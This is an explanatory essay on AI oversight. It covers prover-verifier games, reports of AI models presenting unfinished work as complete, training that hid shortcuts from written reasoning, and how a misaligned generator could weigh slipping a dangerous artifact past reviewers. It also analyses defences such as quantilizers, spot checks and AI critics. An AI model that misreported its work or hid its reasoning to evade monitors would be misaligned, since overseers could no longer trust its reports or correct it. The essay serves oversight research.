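In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) deliberately trained a model to produce convincing mistakes, with the aim of making correct solutions easier to check. A large model, the *prover*, solves grade-school mathematics problems and shows its working. A much smaller model, the *verifier*, estimates whether each solution is correct. A prompt tells the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and the sneaky prover is trained to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

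Ideally the game would produce two properties. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier always accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. The engineers reading the grid list would need something like soundness, meaning that they would catch any flaw the generator could produce. The paper proves that an idealized version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold, but the proof does not cover real neural networks.

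Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the researchers first train the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, including those that provers wrote in earlier rounds. They then train the prover against that verifier. Let $V'(z)$ be the amount by which the verifier's score for a solution $z$ exceeds the average for the prover's attempts at the same problem. The prover's reward is

$$R(z) = \begin{cases} c\,h\,V'(z) & \text{if } V'(z) > 0, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

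where $c$ is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and $h$ is 1 for the helpful role and −1 for the sneaky role. A sneaky prover therefore earns the most for a wrong solution that the verifier finds unusually convincing. Both models then return to their starting state, and the next verifier trains on a mixture that includes the new solutions.

The sneaky solutions changed a lot over the rounds. An early one, about how many glasses of lemonade a seller had left, speculated about the seller's relatives. A later one worked out the cost of painting three rooms. It correctly added up 1,150 square feet and noted that a gallon covers 400, but it gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The rest of the solution followed from that one error, so the buyers paid for four gallons instead of three.

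Kirchner and colleagues found the same trend when they had GPT-4 grade small portions of each solution. The worst portion of a sneaky solution stayed clearly wrong, but the average portion got better, so the errors were becoming fewer and more isolated. Fresh attackers also needed more training to find a weakness in the later verifiers, and some verifiers withstood every attack the researchers tried.

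The evidence that these flaws also fool people is weaker. Ten people had a minute to judge each sneaky solution, and their accuracy fell over the rounds but stayed fairly high. The researchers call this pilot study potentially flawed. Participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

The larger human study left out the sneaky solutions. Its 75 participants made nearly 16,000 judgments, with 45 seconds for each solution. They judged the helpful prover's work more accurately in later rounds. By the end, they found it as easy to check as the starting model's, although the prover had become much better at the problems. So the better-supported finding is that training against a small verifier can make honest work easier for people to check.

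The same study tested a prover rewarded only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible while still reaching the right answer. People judged them less accurately and more slowly. The result isn't evidence of selection for approval or of intent, because no judge scored how convincing the solutions were. An artifact can become hard to inspect simply because training doesn't reward readability.

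The sneaky prover shows that selection pressure can produce subtle flaws, but not that a model would produce them without instructions, because its prompt told it to. A variant without the two roles comes closer to ordinary training on approval. The researchers rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score and continued training until fewer than a fifth of its solutions were correct. Optimizing for an imperfect judge eventually produced wrong solutions that nobody had asked for. This usually took longer with later verifiers. In the same flawed pilot, people's accuracy in judging this prover's work did not change significantly.

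Results also depended on how similar the two models were. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they couldn't rule out that badly chosen training settings were the cause. If they are right, a reviewer that resembles the generator may be easier to fool than a weaker, less similar one.

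The verifier could improve only because the researchers had the right answer to every problem, so after each round they could label the solutions that had fooled it and train it on them. Engineers who approve a dangerous grid list get no such correction before the harm occurs.

### One model to answer, another to explain

Making the helpful prover readable lowered its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark to about 60 percent, compared with about 80 percent for the prover trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a *legibility tax* and suggest avoiding it by having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution.

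Kim and Lee (2026) tried this with small models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver only for correctness and then froze it. A second model, the *translator*, rewrote the solver's working in a form that a verifier could check, and its reward depended on keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator received the right answer and tried to argue for a wrong one.

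The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time. The solver got 57.0 percent of test problems right alone and 56.9 percent with the translator. An ordinary prover-verifier game with similar models reached only 22.3 percent. Some of that gap may be because the ordinary prover in this comparison had no separate space to reason before writing its proof.

Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. Separating the solver from the translator also revives Yudkowsky's old worry about a program that selects explanations for their effect on the reader. The solver was wrong on 43 percent of the problems, and the translator still had to present those wrong answers. The training reward takes this into account. Among the more convincing write-ups of a wrong answer, the most convincing receive the lowest reward. But this requires knowing which answers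 are wrong, and people who need to inspect an AI's work usually don't know that.

A translation is most useful when the reader can check every step without trusting whoever wrote it, as with a readable proof. A readable argument that a grid list is fair still requires trust, because a reader could follow all of it and not know what it left out.

### Write-ups that look like finished work

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, April 2026) describes similar behaviour in AI systems that people use for real work. It draws mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. On large tasks that were hard to check, these models often left parts undone but reported success, mentioning the gaps briefly or not at all.

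Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

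Greenblatt often had another copy of the AI review the work. Sometimes the write-up convinced the reviewer that the model had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Such instructions usually helped, as they did for the human code reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiments. The reviewers' ratings could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated got less done but looked better. Running several copies and keeping the best-looking result would therefore tend to select the runs that cheated, much as a search for the most impressive world finds Armstrong's marketing worlds.

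Greenblatt calls this behaviour "apparent-success-seeking". He doubts that it comes from coherent goals or intentional sabotage, and he hadn't seen the Anthropic models tell direct and obviously intentional lies. He thinks the main cause is that training rewarded work on hard-to-check tasks for looking complete, but he infers this from the behaviour and didn't test it by changing the training.

The models' quick admissions give some support to his view, since a generator trying to hide a flaw would be unlikely to admit it when asked. They also suggest that the model had the relevant fact available when it wrote the report without it. Greenblatt notes that this behaviour is often hard to tell from incompetence. He uses these systems in an unusual way, leaving them to work alone for long periods on very difficult tasks, so his experience may overstate how often ordinary users meet the problem.

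He gave about 70 percent odds that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but thought it very likely that something similar would persist on work where even experts disagree. His optimism about the easier cases seems justified so far. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report which found that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

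### When training changes what the model writes down

Observed cheating may fall because models cheat less or because observers catch less of it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which observers would have caught less. Google used the run to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning. Under such pressure, a model may score better by not mentioning a shortcut it takes.

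The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. During training, language about shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

Someone reading the model's reasoning could have concluded that it was taking fewer shortcuts, even if it was taking more. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26 percent, as their typical features did. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would be 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would fall from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would rise from about 11 to 46.

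Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so pressure on the reasoning probably made them rarer in the other one. This is stronger evidence of selection pressure than Greenblatt's observations, because it compares training with and without the suspected cause. It doesn't show intent, since such pressure could make mentions rarer whether or not the model left them out on purpose.

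Here, the model's reasoning hid the shortcuts, but its solutions still showed signs of them, so reviewers who judge only the finished artifact would lose nothing directly. But such training makes a model's written reasoning less reliable, and that reasoning is one of the few sources of evidence about how an artifact was made.

Comparisons like Google's are still uncommon, and most claims about which part of training causes an unwanted behavior rest on plausible argument. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a method, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. If developers could trace misleading write-ups to a particular grading rule, they could change the rule instead of relying on reviewers to catch the write-ups.

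## What limits the generator's search?

Even if a generator can keep its plans out of its written reasoning, it still has to find a dangerous artifact that its reviewers will approve. It needs enough candidates to choose from, the ability to predict what each would do in the real world, and a model of what these particular reviewers notice. It also needs enough capacity to reason about this unseen, and the artifact must be able to do some harm that serves the generator's goals. The grid calculation assumed that the generator had all of this.

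### What the generator has to know

A language model can write thousands of forty-line lists with little compute. In the grid calculation, about 1,400 lists gave a 50% chance of finding a dangerous one that the engineers would miss.

Predicting a list's effects is harder, and a list that looks usefully harmful to the generator may do nothing. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a related problem in robot control. The system considers many possible actions (75 in some tests), predicts each one's safety and success, and carries out the one with the best score. As the number of candidates grows, it increasingly picks actions whose predicted scores are too optimistic. A generator searching for the most useful harm would be prone to the same mistake, and it could test its list only in a simulation.

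A crude rule, like the two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment, may be enough to predict roughly what reviewers will accept. But nobody seems to have measured how well current models can predict what one particular person will overlook. The nearest evidence is *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, which describes a model that sometimes considered, during training, how its actions might shape future models. In some examples it added warnings with training in mind, and in others it used its own behaviour to infer what training had rewarded. The model was reasoning about a grading process in general, which is less specific than knowing the gaps in one engineer's education.

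Whether a generator could benefit from causing harm depends on the task. One with the goal of acquiring computing power could gain from a power-cut list that spared districts with data centres, but it would gain almost nothing from a rule for shelving library books. It is also uncertain whether current models have lasting goals of this kind. Greenblatt attributed the misleading write-ups he saw to training rather than to coherent goals.

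### Thinking without writing it down

Until recently, the generator's need to hide its reasoning looked like a serious obstacle. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so on a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues. People or other AI systems can read those notes. A generator that had to compare many lists and guess how engineers would react to each would probably have to write some of that down.

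In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models had little control over what their written reasoning contained. But in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. They also found that models whose initial training makes them better at predicting text reason better without written steps, as do models with certain architectural changes. They call their measures of both abilities imperfect proxies, but they expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models get more capable.

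In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on its findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best model tested before it could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

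A good student thinking for forty minutes couldn't compare ten thousand lists one by one, but might be able to design a single bad one. Mathematics problems are also an uncertain guide, since predicting an engineer's behavior is a different kind of task. And a model that picked up convincing habits during training, like the ones Wen and colleagues studied, doesn't need to deliberate at all.

Developers may be able to reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three test models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. It's unclear how the training would affect a capable model with its own reasons for hiding something.

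### When the generator misjudges its reviewers

The grid calculation also assumed that the generator always predicted correctly what the engineers would catch. Now suppose that it can recognize dangerous lists but is only fairly good at predicting which of them will pass. As before, 5 percent of dangerous lists fall in the engineers' blind spot. The generator correctly identifies 80 percent of those as lists that will pass, but it also wrongly expects 10 percent of the other dangerous lists to pass.

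If it submits a dangerous list that it has cleared, the chance that the engineers approve it is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.04}{0.135} \approx 0.30.$$

So a generator that is right about the great majority of lists still gets caught 70 percent of the time. Lists the engineers would catch are nineteen times as common as lists they would miss, so even the small share that the generator wrongly clears outnumbers the lists they would miss. If it wrongly cleared only 1 percent of the lists they would catch, its chance of success would rise to 81 percent.

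| Share of catchable lists wrongly cleared | Success against one reviewer | Success against two reviewers |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 30% | 9% |
| 1% | 81% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% |

*Chance that a cleared dangerous list passes. The last column assumes that the reviewers have unrelated blind spots and that the generator predicts each one separately, with the same accuracy and unrelated mistakes.*

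Recognizing more of the real opportunities helps far less. If the generator recognized all of them but still wrongly cleared 10 percent of the others, its chance of success would rise only from 30 to 34 percent. A larger pool doesn't help if the generator only sorts lists into cleared and not cleared, because every cleared list has the same 30 percent chance.

It is hard to say where a real model would fall in the table. The generator's predictions correlate with what the engineers miss at about 0.45 in the first row and about 0.79 in the second. The two-test rule in Wen and colleagues' experiment fell between these, correlating with reviewers' verdicts at 0.59. But that figure covered every kind of program, including ones that plainly failed, and predicting which dangerous artifacts will get through is probably harder.

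A generator could instead rank lists by its confidence in them and submit the top one, in which case a larger pool may help or hurt it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies language models that produce many responses and keep the one with the highest score. The score is only reliable for typical responses, and as the number of candidates grows, the winner becomes less typical and may be worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds a threshold beyond which adding candidates does harm. In one of its simulations, the score was wrong only about the top 5 percent of 60,000 responses. Even so, from about 50 candidates onward, spreading the choice over several high scorers produced a 10 percent better result than always taking the top one.

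The generator faces a version of the problem that Armstrong described for human inspectors. The list it rates most likely to pass may be one where its model of the engineers is wrong. But it can use the same remedies. *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of unusual responses, and a cautious generator could similarly stick to the kinds of flaws it has already seen reviewers miss.

### What it costs to be caught

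A 30 percent chance of success may be worth taking or not, depending on the stakes. Let $p$ be the chance that a dangerous list passes, $G$ what the generator gains if it does, and $L$ what it loses if the engineers catch it, both compared with submitting a safe list. The attempt is worthwhile only if

$$pG > (1-p)L.$$

The gain has to be about 2.4 times the loss at 30 percent, but only about a quarter of the loss at 81 percent. The loss could be large if engineers recognized the trap as deliberate, since they would stop using the generator, and its developers might retrain it and distrust every other copy. If the engineers took the trap for an honest mistake, the loss would be close to zero.

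William Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes penalizing detected misbehavior so heavily that even a tiny chance of detection deters the agent. The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must be more severe the less certain it is. In Saunders's plagiarism example, the overseer can compare an essay with only a few books from a huge library, so picking them at random gives it a small chance of finding the one the agent copied. If that chance is one in a thousand, a penalty a thousand times as large as the gain from copying means that copying isn't worthwhile on average.

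The overseer doesn't need to know the exact chance of detection, because an underestimate makes the penalty larger than necessary, which still deters the agent. But Saunders notes some side effects. An agent choosing between an essay on Shakespeare and one on an obscure blog post might prefer the blog post, because it is less likely to repeat a published book by accident. The scheme also rewards the agent for making any wrongdoing harder to detect, in case something it does turns out to be forbidden.

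The same approach, applied to the grid list, would be a random spot check. Suppose a list does harm in one in a million of the combinations it covers. If the engineers pick one combination at random and study its effects thoroughly, they would need a penalty about a million times the generator's gain to deter it. If they study a thousand combinations, the penalty would need to be only about a thousand times the gain.

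Both versions depend on somebody recognizing the harm when they examine it directly. If nobody can, the chance of detection is zero, and no penalty is large enough. People can also take only so much away from an AI system. During training they can set the penalty as high as they like, but a generator that already has goals may respond to that penalty only as far as it affects those goals. If it expected to gain enough from one successful list, even knowing that it would be replaced after a failure might not stop it.

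### Offering a shorter menu

The operator can also limit the search directly. Armstrong's siren worlds post suggests reducing the future to 25 yes-or-no decisions that people already consider important, which leaves $2^{25}$, or about 33 million, possible outcomes. He thought that so few worlds were unlikely to include one built to deceive, and that some would probably be good because the decisions were important ones. He added that none of the decisions should be about switching on an AI that itself optimizes for passing inspection.

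Whether 33 million is small depends on how common traps are, meaning dangerous candidates that the reviewers would miss. If one outcome in a billion is a trap, a menu of this size has about a 3 percent chance of containing one. If one in 2,000 is a trap, as with the grid list, the menu would contain nearly 17,000. At that rate, the operator would have to cut the menu to six yes-or-no choices, which allow 64 possible lists, to bring the chance down to about 3 percent.

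This restriction is severe. Armstrong expected a search through a thousand random worlds to be fairly safe but to find nothing good, and guessed that finding a good world might require searching a trillion.

He preferred a reader's suggestion of looking through the candidates in order and taking the first acceptable one. No candidate then gets credit for being more impressive than the rest, so a trap has no advantage over an ordinary list. But the engineers approve 90 percent of safe lists, so the first acceptable list would probably be average, and the operator would lose nearly all the benefit of searching. A higher standard would recover some of that benefit, but it would also give an advantage back to traps that can meet it.

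### Sampling from the top instead of taking the best

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts from a distribution $\gamma$ over possible actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by how useful they seem, keeps the best fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks one of those at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer.

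The method has a simple guarantee. Cutting the distribution down to its top fraction $q$ makes each remaining action at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was before. If $c(a) \geq 0$ is the harm an action does, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(a)] \leq \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c(a)].$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of $\gamma$ when $q$ is 10 percent, and at most a hundred times when $q$ is 1 percent. Suppose the operator draws grid lists from a trusted source, and 0.05 percent of them are traps. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1 percent then submits a trap at most 5 percent of the time. It reaches 5 percent only if every trap scores in the top 1 percent, which is what Armstrong feared. Finding a one-in-2,000 list takes about eleven bits of selection, and sampling from the top 1 percent provides fewer than seven.

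The guarantee holds however the candidates are ranked, so the operator could in principle let an untrusted model rank them, as long as the candidates come from a trusted source and the final choice from the top 1 percent is random. Even if a hostile model put every trap in that 1 percent, it would succeed only one time in twenty.

The guarantee fails if the misaligned model does the sampling, because the 0.05 percent figure applies to lists from a source that isn't trying to harm anyone. A generator that writes the candidates itself can fill the top 1 percent, or the whole set, with traps. The restricted menu fails in the same way if the generator chooses the 64 lists on it.

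The table compares these methods for the grid list. It assumes that the quality of safe lists follows a bell curve, that people can rank safe lists correctly, and that every trap outranks every safe list. Quality is in standard deviations above a typical list, so a list at 1 is better than about 84 percent of lists and a list at 2 is better than about 98 percent.

| How the operator chooses | Average quality of a safe choice | Chance of choosing a trap |
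|---|---:|---:|
| One list at random | 0 | 0.05% |
| First list the engineers approve | 0.2 | 0.06% |
| Best of 64 lists | 2.3 | 3% |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 2.7 | 5% |
| Best of 33 million lists | 5.5 | nearly 100% |

*Illustrative figures for candidates from a trusted source. In the second row, the safe lists that the engineers reject are the worst 10 percent.*

At the same risk, a quantilizer gets slightly higher quality than a short menu does. If it sampled from the top 1/64 instead of the top 1 percent, it would have the same 3 percent risk as taking the best of 64, with an average quality of about 2.5. This fits Taylor's result that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep harm within such a bound.

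MIRI also reports that the method depends heavily on the choice of $\gamma$, that it does badly when ordinary actions already tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and that it does badly in repeated games. An operator might tolerate a 5 percent risk once, but one who approved a new list every month for twenty months could face a 64 percent chance of at least one trap, if the risks were independent.

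*Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes a more general objection to a natural way of building a quantilizer, which is to take a model that generates plausible actions and condition it on good results. It argues that the quantilizer becomes more powerful than the original model only by becoming more dangerous, and that it takes a lot of extra computation for what it gains. The point about danger is plainly right, since power and danger both depend on the same $1/q$. But it's still useful to know how much risk comes with a given gain in quality, because an operator who simply takes the most impressive list doesn't know this.

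### Less room in the artifact

Requiring a smaller artifact in a fixed form also reduces the number of artifacts the generator can choose from. If the engineers write all the conditions and let the generator set only ten thresholds, each with four permitted values, about a million lists remain. If one in 2,000 is a trap, roughly 500 of those lists would be traps, so having fewer options gives little assurance by itself.

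A fixed form helps more when it removes the dangerous options. A rule that no district may lose power for more than two hours in any six-hour period would exclude the pair of cuts that drained the clinic's batteries, whichever lines the generator combined. But whoever writes the rule first has to foresee the risk to the clinic, or at least the risk of long and repeated cuts in general.

The engineers can also remove choices that don't affect measured performance. In the earlier example of a list with ten interchangeable pairs of lines, they could require the line that cuts power to fewer people to come first in each pair, which would leave one version instead of 1,024. The generator would lose ten bits of freedom, nearly all of the eleven it would need to pick out a one-in-2,000 trap. On rare evenings, though, the fixed order will be worse than the order an honest generator would have chosen.

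### Asking more than one generator

An operator could also ask several generators for a list, with no way for them to communicate, and compare the results. Two independently written forty-line lists will hardly ever be identical, but a computer can run both on the same situations and report where they cut different districts. A trap that appears in only one list will then show up as a disagreement, even if the engineers would never have noticed it by reading.

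With three lists, the control computer could be set to make a cut only when at least two lists called for it. A harmful cut would then happen only if two generators had listed it for the same situation, so the operator wouldn't need to find the trap.

This works best when the task has one right answer. A shortage can be shared out in several reasonable ways, so honest lists will also disagree in many situations. The engineers might have to look through thousands of harmless disagreements to find one that matters, and they could still misjudge it. A vote among three lists also tends to discard an idea that only one generator had, even if it was the best of the three.

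The generators also have to differ in their goals and in their predictions of what engineers will overlook. Copies of one model share both, so they might choose the same flaw without communicating. Models from different companies are a better choice, but they were trained on much of the same text and may make similar predictions.

### What economists know about delegated choice

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. A *principal* needs a solution and an *agent* with different interests searches for one. The principal can't pay the agent more for a better proposal and can only decide in advance which proposals to accept. A regulator who reviews proposed mergers is in this position, because the companies consider many possible structures and submit one that suits them.

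In 2010, Mark Armstrong and John Vickers analysed a version in which the agent draws its options from a known distribution, and looked for cases where the best acceptance rule can be worked out. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, asked how much the principal loses by delegating. In their model, the agent considers $n$ candidates. Candidate $i$ is worth $x_i$ to the principal and $y_i$ to the agent, and the principal sees only the candidate the agent proposes.

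They prove that the principal can always keep, on average, at least half of what she would have got by choosing from the $n$ candidates herself. She only has to accept any proposal worth more than some threshold $\theta$ to her. This holds however strongly the agent's interests conflict with hers, and she doesn't need to know what the agent wants.

When ties can be ignored, the proof is short. Set $\theta$ so that the best of the $n$ candidates has an even chance of exceeding it. Half the time, then, at least one candidate passes, and the principal gets at least $\theta$. For any particular candidate, there is also at least an even chance that none of the others passes. If this one does, the agent has to propose it, and the principal gets all of its value above $\theta$. Putting these together,

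$$\mathbb{E}[\text{principal's value}] \;\geq\; \tfrac12\,\theta + \tfrac12 \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\max(x_i - \theta,\, 0)\big] \;\geq\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i x_i\big].$$

The principal can keep about 63 percent if the agent's interests are unrelated to hers rather than possibly opposed. If she can also see how much a proposal benefits the agent, she can keep nearly 75 percent when $n$ is large, by demanding more from proposals that are especially good for the agent. More elaborate arrangements don't help in this model, because she can get the same result as any of them with a suitable rule for accepting or rejecting a single proposal. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, describes later work showing that the principal can still keep a constant fraction under a wide range of constraints when the agent selects several items at once.

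This is surprisingly good news about misaligned agents, but it depends on the principal being able to tell what a proposal is worth to her. If engineers could do that for grid lists, they would never approve a dangerous one. If they judge by appearance, they get a list that looks at least half as good as the best-looking one available, but the theorem doesn't limit how bad the list really is. The economists' problem is an agent who proposes something mediocre because it suits him, whereas the problem in a siren world is that the principal is wrong about $x$.

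The threshold also depends on $n$, and Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how hard the agent searched may matter more than knowing how much it gains. An operator who pays for a fixed number of drafts knows $n$, but an operator whose generator considers alternatives without writing them down does not. The shift towards unwritten reasoning therefore also makes it harder to set the right standard.

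### Removing hidden behaviour without finding it

These limits make a trap less likely to reach the reviewers or get past them. Cryptographers have shown that it is sometimes possible to accept an artifact that contains a trap and still make the trap harmless.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) considers a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns. The model is 90 percent accurate, but its maker has hidden a list of favoured people whose returns it always passes. Earlier work by Goldwasser and others had shown that inspection can't always find hidden behaviour like this. The paper compares its remedy to handwashing, which removes germs people can't see and does no harm if there are none.

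An old trick for correcting faulty programs shows how this can work. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts numbers that wrap around at some limit, as on a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. Someone who wants $x + y$ can pick a random number $u$ and compute

$$P\big(P(x, +, u),\; +,\; P(y, -, u)\big).$$

The two $u$'s cancel, so the answer should be $x + y$. The user has asked $P$ three questions, each with a 15 percent chance of a wrong answer, so the result is wrong at most 45 percent of the time. After many repetitions with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right, even if nobody knows which inputs $P$ gets wrong.

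Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models whose correct answers lie close to a straight-line formula. To get a prediction for one person, the user picks two random points on a line through that person's data, asks the suspect model about those points, and uses a straight line through the two answers to calculate the person's result. The user repeats this and takes the median. The user never asks the model about the person it was built to favour. Asking about slightly altered versions of the person's data wouldn't be enough, because whoever hid the behaviour could have corrupted the answers for all similar cases too.

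For some yes-or-no tasks, the researchers can replace the whole model. They use the suspect model only to find which patterns in the data matter, then measure the strength of each pattern on fresh, correctly labelled examples. Any accurate model would give the defender essentially the same replacement, so it no longer matters which one the attacker chose. Fixing the order of interchangeable lines in the grid list also removes a choice from the attacker, on a smaller scale.

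The method requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the user can check with a random sample of real cases. It also requires the correct answers to follow a simple enough pattern, such as a straight-line formula, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. This second condition is the only one the user has to take on trust. The model's maker can't tamper with it, because it concerns the world and not the model. The theorems also assume that the user knows how inputs are distributed, and several require every input to be equally likely.

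In the basic straight-line method, errors grow with the number of facts in each case, because the user is extending a line from distant points. With 40 facts, the suspect model has to be about 800 times more accurate on most inputs than the answer the user wants to rely on. A refined version doesn't need as much accuracy, provided that the random noise in the real data isn't malicious. The procedure also has to take fewer resources than training a new model from scratch, or there would be no reason to use the suspect one.

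The grid list meets few of these conditions. The combinations of facts that describe real evenings are far from equally likely, and there is no reason to expect the best pattern of power cuts to follow a simple formula. If it did, the engineers could probably write the list themselves. The lack of correct answers is a harder problem. The method needs them to check that the model is accurate and sometimes to rebuild it, but nobody has a set of evenings labelled with the fair way to share the cuts.

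## Can other AI systems or formal proofs find what people miss?

An AI critic reads the forty lines, points to one and describes what could go wrong, so the engineers only have to decide whether the critic is right. It doesn't need a set of evenings labelled with the right answer. Christiano and Leike both rely on this division of labour because a flaw is usually easier to confirm than to find. The critic still has to find the flaw, and in 2026 several research groups measured how often AI systems do.

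### How often do AI critics notice?

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and had a language model plant one serious flaw in each. A typical design was about 1,050 words long, and the edit changed about 2 percent of it. For example, an edit might give one method more tuning than its rival, so that a win would not show the method was better.

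The critic saw the original and tampered versions of a design and picked the sounder one, then chose again with the order swapped. Guessing would get both right 25 percent of the time. The best models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, got both right 78 to 79 percent of the time. The older Opus 4.6 did so 43 percent of the time, so critics are improving quickly. But a real reviewer doesn't have the original for comparison. When models scored each design alone, Opus 5 rated the original above the tampered version 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

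These scores probably understate how well the models do on ordinary flaws. The researchers discarded pairs that were easy for some models, and their human check suggests that only about 86 percent of the planted flaws are real and serious. Discarding the easy pairs also makes the test more relevant to a misaligned generator, which would select more strongly for flaws that AI reviewers get wrong.

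The models often pointed out the planted flaw but still chose the tampered design because it looked more specific or followed common practice. Telling a model that one design contained a flaw helped, and telling it the category of flaw helped more. Human code reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiments similarly improved when asked to review for security. So an operator should probably ask a critic for the worst problem it can find rather than an overall verdict.

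### Three critics with the same gaps

Ebadian and colleagues also report how often three strong models from different companies (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7) failed on the same pair. Adjusted for planted flaws that the human reviewers rejected, their counts imply that each model failed on about 26 percent of pairs on average. If the failures were independent, all three models would fail together on less than 2 percent of pairs, but they did so on about 12 percent. Critics from three companies therefore give much less protection than three independent critics would.

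A critic built from the same model as the generator is likely to be even worse. The two probably share more blind spots, and the generator can predict the critic's objections with little compute by checking what it would object to itself. It can't secretly consult the engineers ten thousand times, but it may be able to do that with a copy of the critic. Consistent with this, Kirchner and colleagues found that a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust with training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes commercial systems in which automated optimization tended to find the AI judge's errors until mechanical checks made the final decision.

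A model's failures also depend on how people pose the question. Whether a model judged a pair of designs correctly when comparing them correlated only weakly with whether it did so when scoring each design alone (correlations of 0.17 to 0.26). An operator could ask the critic in several ways that the generator can't anticipate, and the generator would then have fewer misses to rely on.

### What people find and what AI finds

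The critic's blind spots would matter less if they differed from the engineers'. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, compared human reviews of 600 machine learning papers with reviews from five automated systems. They pooled every flaw that any reviewer raised and had a small language model check each one against the paper. The most thorough automated system, Reviewer2, found 64 percent of the critical flaws on average, and the human reviews found 31 percent. The other four systems found between 20 and 35 percent.

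Reviewer2's lead depends on which model does the checking. On a subset of 150 papers, it shrank to six percentage points (43 against 37 percent) when the researchers used Claude Haiku 5.5. The pool also leaves out any flaw that everybody missed, so these figures don't measure how much remained unfound.

In one case study, Reviewer2 and three human reviewers found 20 valid flaws in a paper, all minor. Reviewer2 alone found nine, the people alone found another nine, and both found the other two. Reviewer2 had worked through the equations and noticed, for instance, that one derivation assumed the gradients of different parameters were independent. The people noticed that an important claim was only a conjecture, and that the paper never directly measured a property it claimed to promote. On a second paper, Reviewer2 found 14 flaws and a group of four people found 14 different ones. The researchers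 chose these cases as illustrations, so the overlap may usually be larger.

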